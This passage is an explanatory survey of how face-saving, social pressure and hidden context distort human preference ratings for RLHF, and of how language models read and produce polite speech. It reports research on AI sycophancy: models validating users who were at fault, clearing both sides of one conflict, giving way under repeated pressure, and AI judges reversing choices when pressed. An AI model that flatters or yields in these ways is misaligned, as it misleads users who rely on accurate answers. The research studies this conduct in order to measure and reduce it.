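| Raters who imagine being overheard | Picks of the blunt answer | Learned lead of the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 2.0 |
| A quarter | 69% | 0.8 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 31% | −0.8 |
| All | 12% | −2.0 |

The private value is 2 in every row. A developer who moved raters from their homes to a shared office might change the score a lot without changing anyone's taste.

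Recording who gave each rating helps only partly. If each rater judged 20 such pairs, the developer would see that some pick the blunt answer about 18 times and others about twice. But someone who likes bluntness by 2 and fears losing 4 by choosing it makes the same picks as someone who likes tact by 2. Training a separate reward model for each rater would therefore attribute a preference for tact to everyone who usually picks the tactful answer, though half of them prefer bluntness.

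### Why comparisons count heads

An imagined audience is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context: anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity and the instructions she received are other examples. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count,

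BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ p(a, b)

Here A is the set of possible responses, the sum runs over every response b in A, and p(a, b) is the probability that a beats b, averaged over hidden contexts. Borda count is also a voting rule, in which a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower.

The count depends on how often a response wins and much less on how strongly raters feel. If the loss of face from being overheard rises from 4 to 10, the raters who imagine colleagues almost never pick the blunt answer. The blunt answer's average value across all raters, after subtracting loss of face, falls from 0 to −3, but its share of picks falls only from 50 to 44 percent and its learned lead only from 0 to −0.24.

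Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of an assistant that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If reading about the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80 percent who are well off and raises it by 10 for each of the others, the average gain is 1.2. But answers that mention the grants still lose four comparisons out of five. People who would suffer badly from a public embarrassment could be outvoted in the same way if they were a minority of the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous.

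They prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. The ranking is still correct if hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Face doesn't meet this condition, because it lowers the value of blunt answers but not tactful ones.

Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who likes answer A best and sees B as its only serious rival can help A by picking a poor answer C over B. Her pick then reflects an attempt to influence the model rather than a taste or a norm.

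HH-RLHF is a real case of two standards merged into one score. Raters picked the more helpful and honest response in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They also trained a model that estimates a range of values for each response instead of a single score. A cautious version scores each response near the bottom of its estimated range.

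| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range also helps detect hidden context. In one version of the method, the prompt and response accounted for 89 percent of the variation in value with helpfulness labels, 77 percent with harmlessness labels, and only 53 percent with both. Another version gave 63, 53 and 41 percent, so the drop when both kinds of label are used is more informative than the percentages themselves.

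Scoring answers lower when raters disagree about them makes sense if the disagreement is about danger, but it may backfire if the disagreement is about manners. If a reward model predicts that raters will disagree about blunt answers and agree about tactful ones, this cautious scoring will favor tact, even for a user who is alone and wants to know about the rent.

### What "better" leaves to the rater

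Developers usually give raters few instructions for choosing between conflicting aims. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters to judges who must weigh one legal principle against another. In its example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. Raters will pick different answers depending on whether they care most about accuracy, getting the user to see an expert or reducing the user's anxiety.

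Buyl and colleagues measured this latitude in HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, and concluded that raters have too much of it and often use it arbitrarily. Some choices that seem arbitrary may follow a principle missing from the list, such as not humiliating the user. They also found that reward models can closely reproduce the raters' priorities, but that a language model trained with such a reward may not. An assistant may therefore fail to learn a norm that its reward model has learned accurately.

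### Raters in different countries

If norms about tact differ between societies, raters from different countries should disagree systematically. Several datasets now record where raters come from. DICES (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from people in the United States and India. D3CODE (2024) asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries which sentences were offensive, and PRISM (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries chat with language models and score the replies. In the newer Community Alignment dataset, raters in five countries compared four replies at a time.

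*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,490 questions about culture and 31,700 responses. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese scored the responses from 1 to 10 for how well they fit what native speakers expect. The raters' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese.

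Agreement is this high partly because CARE asked what is culturally appropriate, and people can agree about that without wanting it for themselves. Vignoles and colleagues' survey found a similar difference between perceived and personal face values in Japan and Korea. CARE also had very few raters. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people did the main work, and nine others checked samples of it.

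CARE's ratings may be enough to teach a model manners. After Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, was trained on CARE, its average score rose from 6.49 to 6.89 on Chinese questions, from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arabic ones and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese ones. On questions about social norms, the gains were 0.35 for Chinese, 0.60 for Arabic and 0.13 for Japanese. An assistant needs to know these norms to avoid offending people, but the ratings don't show what each Japanese user would like to hear.

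These results do not show how much of the disagreement among raters is due to their country. CARE's three groups rated different questions in different languages, so researchers cannot separate the effect of country from the effect of the question. To measure how much each source contributes to the disagreement, they would need people in several countries to rate the same answers, each more than once and with more than one wording.

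The last two requirements matter because raters also disagree with themselves, which their country cannot explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request in more technical language.

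Other demographic, ideological and psychological traits also explained little or none of the difference in how consistent annotators were. Because this result is about consistency, it doesn't show whether people from different places give higher or lower ratings on average.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call these answers non-attitudes. Other ratings express a view the rater formed on the spot, or reflect a flaw in the task. Raters may also interpret the same question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally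 supportive.

Researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated, and in 20 percent of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then studied 44 of these cases with identical prompts and responses, and classified 57 percent as non-attitudes and 32 percent as views constructed on the spot. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. The 57 and 32 percent figures describe only ratings that changed by at least 15 points, and most repeated ratings were steadier.

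In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts an average of 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would work better.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat a rating as more likely to be genuine if it stays the same over time and across wordings. These checks are useful against noise, but they won't detect face-saving. A guest who has learned never to accept a first offer of food would pass both, though she is hungry every time. A rater who imagines being alone on Monday and overheard on Tuesday would pick the blunt answer 88 percent of the time on Monday and 12 percent on Tuesday. She would fail, though her tastes and manners haven't changed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge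 a related limit, that consistency checks can't detect people who steadily apply a different meaning of "helpful."

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice. In earlier experiments, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. They noticed only 13 percent of the swaps and explained choices they had never made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

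Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses online. Four times per person, when asking for the reasons behind a choice, Wu showed the response the person had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants let 91 percent of the 200 swaps pass without objection. One participant had picked an answer connecting the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information."

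However, nine participants who never objected during the task could describe the swaps when asked afterward. Some may have noticed in time but kept quiet because correcting the researcher seemed rude or because they feared for their pay. Wu points out that if nobody objects, the label is wrong whether or not the participant noticed the swap. But ordinary rating platforms don't swap responses, and the participants' original picks may have been sincere. The experiment therefore shows that people defend their choices weakly, but not how many labels in real datasets are wrong.

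Wu also reversed labels before training. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved once 16 percent of labels were reversed for a small reward model and 33 percent for a larger one. Accuracy, the usual quality check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of labels were reversed. With 30 percent reversed, errors did much more harm on pairs of nearly equal quality than on pairs with a clear winner. If fear of seeming rude mostly changes choices between almost equally good answers, the errors it causes could do more damage than the same number of random ones.

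AI judges, which some developers use instead of human raters, don't solve the problem. When Wu put explicit social pressure on thirteen models that had just made a choice, the median model reversed that choice 91 percent of the time.

### Do raters reward flattery?

A norm against contradicting people would show up in ratings as a preference for answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They had an AI grader score how far responses in three datasets validated the user's claims. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more validating response than the less validating one.

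| Claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested claims about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

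Overall, raters in all three datasets slightly favored validation, often when the user was right. When validation was less clearly warranted, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena still tended to reward it, while those in Community Alignment often penalized it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback is a weaker source of flattery than many people think. They found a larger effect when they gave trained models a profile of the user before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

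Raters preferred validation more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. They may have wanted to protect the user's face, or simply to give users what they asked for. When more depended on the user's claim, the preference for validation rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

The datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute Community Alignment's result to its international raters. Chatbot Arena's voters asked their own questions, so a correction was aimed at them. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers imagined being the user. Community Alignment's raters took part in a project about diverse values and may have judged the answers as outsiders. If it is mainly the person corrected who loses face, these roles alone could produce some of the differences in results.

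Even a weak preference can have large effects once a developer trains a model to maximize the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that such training makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior goes together with higher reward in the original model's responses, with extra weight on the highest rewards. In the simplest case, suppose the original model endorses a user's false belief with probability p, and endorsing earns d more reward than correcting. After training with strength k, the probability is

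p · exp(k · d) / (p · exp(k · d) + 1 − p)

In Chatbot Arena comparisons where one response was more validating, that response won 59 percent of the time, a lead of d = 0.36. If that lead also applied to false beliefs and p were 30 percent, the model would endorse them 64 percent of the time at k = 4 and 94 percent at k = 10. With Community Alignment's lead of 0.10, the figures would be 39 and 54 percent. These endorsement rates are only illustrative, because a real reward also depends on accuracy, which can offset the lead.

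Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the original model's level. The penalty works whatever the raters' motives were, so a developer can't use it to learn whether users would welcome being corrected or would only accept it in private.

### People who know that an AI is learning

Raters may answer differently because they know that somebody will use their answers. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people play the ultimatum game, in which a partner proposes how to split $10 and the player accepts or rejects. If the player rejects, neither gets anything. The researchers told about half of the players that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These players rejected more of the unfair offers, worth $1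 to $3, and so gave up money. In a second experiment, players did the same to train an AI that only other people would meet.

An IRL system trained on those choices would overestimate how much people normally pay to punish unfairness. The players may have wanted a fairer AI, but they may also have felt watched, because they saw a picture of a webcam on the screen. Only the training group saw this picture, so the experiment can't separate the two motives.

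The change also lasted. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even though the researchers told them their choices no longer trained anything. The researchers concluded that rejecting these offers had become a habit. A developer who collected public ratings first and private ones afterward might therefore underestimate the difference between them.

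In other experiments, knowing that they were training an AI didn't always make people behave better. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), participants divided money between themselves and others, and their choices trained an algorithm. Knowing that the algorithm would affect future participants made them more generous only if it might also harm the current participants themselves. A later study (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025) found that people acted more selfishly when their choice was one of many in the training data, apparently because they felt less responsible. This may be closer to the position of a paid rater, whose picks are combined with thousands of others.

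People also try to guess what their judge values. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college. In one, participants rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody would assess them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. They believed that an AI gives more weight to analysis than to intuition. Participants who were asked to consider why that belief might be wrong described themselves much as participants did to a human assessor.

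The participants were not rating AI answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to raters. But the study isolates the motive of a rater who wants to please her employer. Changing only what participants believed about the judge changed how they presented themselves, even though the judge never expressed a preference.

### An experiment that could detect face-saving

Disagreement among raters can't show on its own that anyone is saving face. None of the rating datasets above compares people who think others will see their picks with people who don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the closest earlier research as focused on fairly stable characteristics of raters, and proposes auditing how one rater's judgments change with working conditions. The audience a rater imagines is one such condition. A typical rating task, like the pen scenario that gave no details,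 leaves people to fill in the social setting. Raters in two countries might therefore disagree because they imagine different audiences, even if they like the same answers.

To find out, researchers could write pairs of answers that contain the same information, one bluntly and one tactfully, and randomly assign raters to three groups. In the first, no one could link a pick to a rater. The second would be told that fellow raters will see their picks and names, and the third that only the AI company will. Within each group, researchers would ask some raters which answer they would rather receive, others which is more proper, and the rest simply which is better.

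| Raters pick the tactful answer more often | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| When fellow raters will see their names | Fear of disapproval |
| When only the company will see their picks | A guess at what the employer wants |
| When asked what is proper, but not when asked what they want to receive | A norm that they don't apply to themselves |
| Equally in all groups, including when asked what they want to receive | A taste for tact, or a norm they follow in private |

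The change in log-odds between the anonymous and named groups would estimate the sanction cost c. If each rater made one pick, the researchers would need about 385 raters in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in blunt picks from 60 to 50 percent. Running the experiment in several countries would show whether societies differ in what people like or only in how much an audience matters to them.

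Being watched might also make raters more careful. The researchers could check by including pairs in which one answer contains a plain factual error and manners play no part. If named raters catch more errors, closer attention may explain part of the change in their other picks. The researchers should show some pairs twice to measure how often raters contradict themselves, and keep each rater in one group throughout, given how long the habit lasted in the ultimatum game. They should also track who drops out after learning about the audience. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) warn in *Opting In?* that people who agree to train an AI may differ from those who refuse.

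An easier method is to ask indirectly. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) cites survey research in which neutral, third-person questions reduced socially desirable answers. A rater might say that "most users" would want the blunt answer when she wouldn't admit to wanting it herself. But she might be wrong about most users, just as the men in Florida may have been wrong about how readily their peers would throw a punch.

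## How well language models read and use face-saving speech

When a rater picks a tactful answer over a blunt one, a developer can only guess what she thought of the blunt one. People face the same problem in conversation. If Bob recites a poem and Ann calls it "good," she may mean it, or she may be sparing his feelings. Listeners can often tell which she means, and psychologists have described how they could do it. Language models now receive such speech from users and produce it themselves.

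### How a listener can see through politeness

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, treat Ann's remark as a choice between competing goals. She privately rates the poem from zero to three hearts, and wants both to inform Bob and to make him feel good. If φ is the weight she gives to informing him, the value to her of saying w about a poem worth s hearts is

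U(w; s, φ) = φ · ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) · E(hearts | w)

P(s | w) is the probability that someone who took words literally would assign to the true rating after hearing w, and E(hearts | w) is the average rating he would expect. The full model also subtracts a small cost for longer phrases. Ann chooses her words by the Boltzmann rule, and Bob reasons backward to both the rating and her motives:

P(s, φ | w) ∝ P(w | s, φ) · P(s) · P(φ)

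Suppose Ann can say only "terrible," "bad," "good" or "amazing," that β = 4, and that Bob starts with no idea how good the poem was. With the word meanings listed in *Social reasoning about social reasoning*, a tutorial on the model, he should interpret "good" as follows:

| What Bob believes about Ann | No hearts | One heart | Two hearts | Three hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She only wants to inform him (φ = 1) | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
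| She mostly wants to be kind (φ = 0.25) | 26% | 44% | 24% | 5% |

A kind Ann would probably have called an excellent poem "amazing," so "good" is faint praise from her. If Bob initially thinks Ann is as likely to be kind as not, hearing "good" raises the probability that she is being kind from 50 to 67 percent, and leaves a 47 percent chance that the poem deserved one heart or none. As with the guest's refusal, he needs to know something about the speaker before he can learn much from her words.

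Yoon and colleagues add a third goal, appearing both honest and kind. It explains why Ann might say "It wasn't terrible" about a terrible poem, a remark that is neither informative nor very flattering. In their experiment, 202 people in the United States chose what Ann would say when she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They chose more of these negated phrases for bad poems when she wanted to be both. The choices were at least 50,000 times as probable under the model with all three goals as under the next best version. When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, the fitted weights were 0.54 for appearing honest and kind, 0.36 for informing and 0.11 for kindness.

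Participants chose from eight phrases for a fictional Ann to say, so the weights may not carry over to real conversations. The third goal is also disputed, since *How to handle the truth* proposes a model in which indirect speech emerges from truthfulness and kindness alone.

A ritual refusal depends less on such calculations, because the guest says what is customary in that house. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* adds the influence of custom by combining a speaker's own payoff with what her community expects.

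Language models can already produce much of this behavior in English. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) found that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key effects from research on polite speech.

### Ritual politeness in Persian

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell his passenger, "Be my guest this time." A language model might recognize this as a ritual phrase and produce the expected reply, which is to insist on paying. It could do both without being able to infer whether this driver would really like to give a free ride.

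*We Politely Insist* introduces TaarofBench, a benchmark that mainly tests whether models produce the expected reply. It has 450 role-play scenarios, and in 70 percent of them Persian manners call for taarof. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a CEO whose employee has brought everyone a traditional drink should accept it, because declining could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected conduct, and its verdict matched human judgment for 94 percent of a sample of 50 replies.

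| | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The human baselines are also rough, with only 11 people in each group.

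Even these models could do better than their scores in the table. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, accuracy in those where taarof was expected rose by 33 percentage points for GPT-4o, 32 for DeepSeek V3 and 25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Naming Iran in an English prompt made little difference for the same three models. They had apparently learned more about the custom than they showed when the scenarios were in English.

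The smaller model Llama 3 also improved, from 37.2 to 57.6 percent, when its prompt included 12 examples. It reached 79.5 percent, close to the native speakers, after the researchers trained it on pairs of appropriate and inappropriate replies. They trained it on only 345 scenarios and tested it on 105 others, so a developer who knows which custom a model lacks can probably teach it with little data.

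Rewarding politeness in general would not have the same effect. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent of its replies were culturally right where taarof was expected. Thanking the driver warmly and getting out without paying is polite by the classifier's standard, but it is not the response taarof calls for.

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. GPT-4o insisted on paying a woman's restaurant bill because it was "customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal." The model had assumed it was playing a man, but taarof would have called for the same offer regardless of anyone's sex.

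The larger limitation is that TaarofBench scores conduct against a norm and does not measure what anyone privately wants. In one scenario, a guest has declined chocolate several times because he is full, and the host says he won't take no for an answer. The expected reply is to accept out of respect, even if the guest does not intend to eat. One non-Iranian participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!" The researchers rightly list this as a cultural misunderstanding, but the answer also accurately conveys that the guest doesn't want chocolate. A model trained to give the expected reply would learn to act like a good guest, but an assistant serving that guest would need to know that he was full.

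*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that politeness rituals are too narrow a basis for judging whether a model fits a culture. That is fair, but a narrow focus on taarof is useful here because what people say in this ritual regularly differs from what they mean.

### Recognizing refusals in other languages

More recent tests suggest that models still take ritual phrases literally. *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models in four Indian languages. At a Malayalam wedding, a young relative may accept a gift of cash while saying that it wasn't necessary. The models predicted a genuine rejection. They also read a customary farewell, "I will go and come back," as a promise to return at once.

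Tests of recognition can overrate a model that accepts everything. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, described a proper and an improper way to behave for each of 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. They tested seven models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Some accepted both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. Qwen2-7B accepted 84 percent of the proper descriptions but rejected only 19 percent of the improper ones.

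Further training on Persian text did not solve this. Llama 3.1 accepted 63 percent of the proper versions and rejected 73 percent of the improper ones. After further training on Persian, it accepted 91 percent and rejected 30 percent. Overall, average accuracy on the two kinds fell from 68 to 60.5 percent, though a test of proper conduct alone would have shown a large improvement. These are small models, and the result may not hold for the largest ones.

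Evidence from East Asian languages is thinner. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tested how models interpret indirect remarks that accompany pictures. As Korean remarks became more indirect, commercial models built for Korean consistently outperformed multilingual commercial ones. This fits the gains from Persian prompts, although the remarks were not specifically refusals.

A Japanese test in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) does include refusals, but the model has to complete a refusal rather than interpret one. The wrong options include direct refusals that are grammatical but socially inappropriate. The items were written for the paper from standard references. A model could learn to choose the indirect form and still fail to notice when a user has turned something down.

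In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) asked native Chinese and Japanese speakers to judge replies that an assistant suggested for use in conversations. Their system first reads the context, then asks the user a clarifying question if it seems necessary. The nine Chinese speakers ranked its replies significantly above those of two simpler systems. The three Japanese speakers, who judged matched versions, showed no significant overall preference. The two groups favored the same system in five of ten scenarios, but three Japanese judges are too few to establish whether Chinese and Japanese speakers differ. Also, a reply that sounds appropriate may not express what the user wanted to say.

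Even in English, explicit signs of politeness are easier for language models to read than indirect ones. Experts who reviewed a model's judgments for *T-FIX* (2025) found it reliable on "please" and "thank you." But it put too much weight on phrases such as "maybe" and "could you," which did not always express politeness.

### Protecting the user's face

A chatbot also uses face-saving speech when it answers someone who has behaved badly. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw on Goffman's work to define social sycophancy as preserving a user's face too much. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model gave up a correct answer to agree with the user. Cheng and colleagues wanted to include personal advice, where there may be no correct answer.

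One study compared 11 models with people who had answered the same 3,027 requests for advice. Another model, GPT-4o, labeled the responses, and its labels agreed with the majority of three human experts at least 83 percent of the time.

| Response to a request for advice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 22% | 72% |
| Avoids giving clear guidance | 21% | 84% |
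| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 60% | 88% |

The difference was nearly as large when the user was at fault. Cheng and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole in which commenters agreed that the poster had behaved badly. Averaged over the three measures, the models protected the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than the top-voted comments did.

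The size of these gaps depends on whom the researchers chose for comparison. Reddit commenters risk little by being blunt, because they are writing to strangers on a forum where people have asked to be judged. The same commenters might validate a friend's feelings much more often. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum reflects mainly Western and American norms, and that indirect advice may be polite elsewhere.

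They therefore added a test that depends less on any one norm. They took 1,591 conflicts in which commenters had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each from the wrongdoer's side. A model should not clear both people, whatever its moral standards. On average, the models cleared both people in 48 percent of cases, ranging from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for the smallest Llama. GPT-5 did so in 22 percent. The retelling may have made some wrongdoers look better than they were, which would sometimes make clearing both reasonable, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences between models reading the same stories.

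Cheng and colleagues also rewrote users' posts in the third person, so that the person at fault was no longer the one asking. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4o's validation rate fell from 76 to 32 percentage points above the human rate. Much of this excess therefore depended on whether the user stood to lose face. However, the model became slightly more likely to accept the story's framing.

### Warmth and giving way

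*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) objects that ELEPHANT can count warmth as sycophancy. It describes a user whose peers have just humiliated him for believing that the earth is flat. A good reply would say firmly that the earth is round and acknowledge that the humiliation hurt. ELEPHANT's measure of validation could count that acknowledgment against the model.

The objection is right about that measure, though Cheng and colleagues had said that validation is sometimes appropriate and compared models with the human rate, not with zero. The objection doesn't apply to their finding about conflicts, because telling both sides that they did nothing wrong goes beyond warmth.

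Pulipaka and colleagues test language models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who presses for a favorable answer or shares a worry. A judge model separately scores whether the assistant gave way without good reason and whether it responded to what the user had shared. The assistant fails on support if it overlooks or misrepresents the user's feelings, or overrides the user's choices. The test has 390 scenarios for giving way and 110 for support.

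The researchers tested eight models from 2026. The table shows failure rates for two of them under different instructions.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash gives way | Gemini 3.8 Flash fails to support | GPT-6 Astra gives way | GPT-6 Astra fails to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

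Current models therefore still give way often, and a simple instruction can largely prevent it but makes them colder. The instruction in the last row avoids much of this coldness, but the researchers tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Most failures came under pressure. Of the failures the judge attributed to the model giving way, 94 percent occurred after its first reply, so a single-question test would miss them. The conversations were all in English, with a simulated user that followed a script and had no preferences of its own. Neither ELEPHANT nor FIGS asked the people seeking advice whether they preferred comfort or correction, so a good score on either shows only that a reply met the researchers' standard.

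### Advice from a "native speaker"

Developers who want a model to respect another culture's manners sometimes tell it to answer in English as a native speaker of that culture's language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested whether this gives the same advice as asking in that language and translating the answer back. The researchers put 600 questions from an online forum about interpersonal skills to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in English and 12 other languages.

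GPT-5.5 gave different advice when it wrote in Korean than when it wrote in English as a native Korean speaker. One user asked about a boyfriend who answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to." In Korean, the model suggested telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack." The speech it suggested in English ended with a warning that otherwise "we're not solving anything."

Across the models and languages, the personas used more positive and friendly words but paid less attention to the other person's feelings and gave less concrete advice. When they had to choose a course of action, they leaned more toward confrontation and less toward indirect approaches such as mediation or compromise. Friendly vocabulary was thus a poor sign of concern for face, just as general politeness had been a poor sign of taarof.

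The gaps in attention to feelings and in concreteness were smaller for Japanese, Korean and Chinese than for several European languages, so the choice of method could create or hide apparent differences between cultures. Won and Hu warn that their results describe the models and are not evidence about real speakers. They did not ask Koreans which answer was closer to what they would say themselves. The questions also came from an English-language forum, and translation may have changed the tone of some answers.

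### Checking words against recorded goals

To test whether a model can infer what a speaker wants from face-saving speech, researchers need a record of what she wanted before she spoke. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) collected something close to this from 4,061 participants in more than 75 countries. Participants played a buyer or seller arguing by text over a basketball jersey the buyer had bought for a sick nephew. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey, and each side learned that the other had posted negative reviews attacking its reputation.

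Before the argument, participants filled in an 18-item questionnaire about dignity, face and honor in their culture. They also privately divided 100 points among four goals: the refund, an apology, the removal of the other side's review and what happened to their own review. Afterward, they ranked what they thought their partner had wanted. If no human partner was available within seven minutes, GPT-4 played the other side.

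In one exchange, a disputant writes that he doesn't want an apology and only wants the bad review taken down. The remark would be face-saving if he had put 40 points on an apology and sincere if he had put none. Researchers could have a language model estimate the points from the chat, score its accuracy, and check whether it makes larger errors for people who report strong norms of honor or face. Hale and colleagues cite earlier work on friendlier negotiations in which the conversation did reveal participants' private goals.

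The points are still an imperfect record of what people wanted. Participants earned a bonus for achieving the goals they had given points to, so someone who cared about an apology but expected a refund to be easier to get could earn more by putting the points on the refund. The questionnaire asks about a participant's culture, so a high score for honor may describe that culture better than it describes the participant.

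## How an assistant should weigh stated goals against face-saving conduct

An assistant that understands a user's face-saving remark and knows what she privately wants must still decide how to respond. A guest who says she isn't hungry may be glad of a second offer, but a woman who tells her family that she is happy at home may need everyone to take her at her word. Writers on AI alignment have proposed different aims for an assistant, and four bear on this decision. The assistant could do what the user says, serve the want she keeps to herself, do what she would endorse on reflection, or follow norms suited to its role.

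### Instructions, intentions and wants

Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. In the case of the hungry guest they lead to different actions:

| What the assistant follows | What it does when she declines the first offer |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Clears the table |
| Her expressed intentions | Offers again, if it knows that her "no" was good manners |
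| Her revealed preferences | Clears the table, since she usually declines |
| Her informed preferences | Whatever she would want if she were rational and knew, for example, how little the host minds |
| Her interests | Makes sure she eats, if she needs to |
| Values | Whatever she or her society thinks it morally ought to do |

A guest's instruction differs from her intention when she refuses an offer as a ritual, because the refusal has a conventional meaning. She and the host both expect another offer, so an assistant that makes one carries out her intention without prying into a secret. Gabriel notes that an AI system may need to understand a culture and its practices even to do this.

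Some face-saving remarks work only if people believe them. When Ann calls Bob's bad poem "good," she hopes he will take it as praise. An assistant that sees through such a remark has learned something the speaker was trying to hide, so it needs a better reason to act on that knowledge than on something the speaker wasn't hiding.

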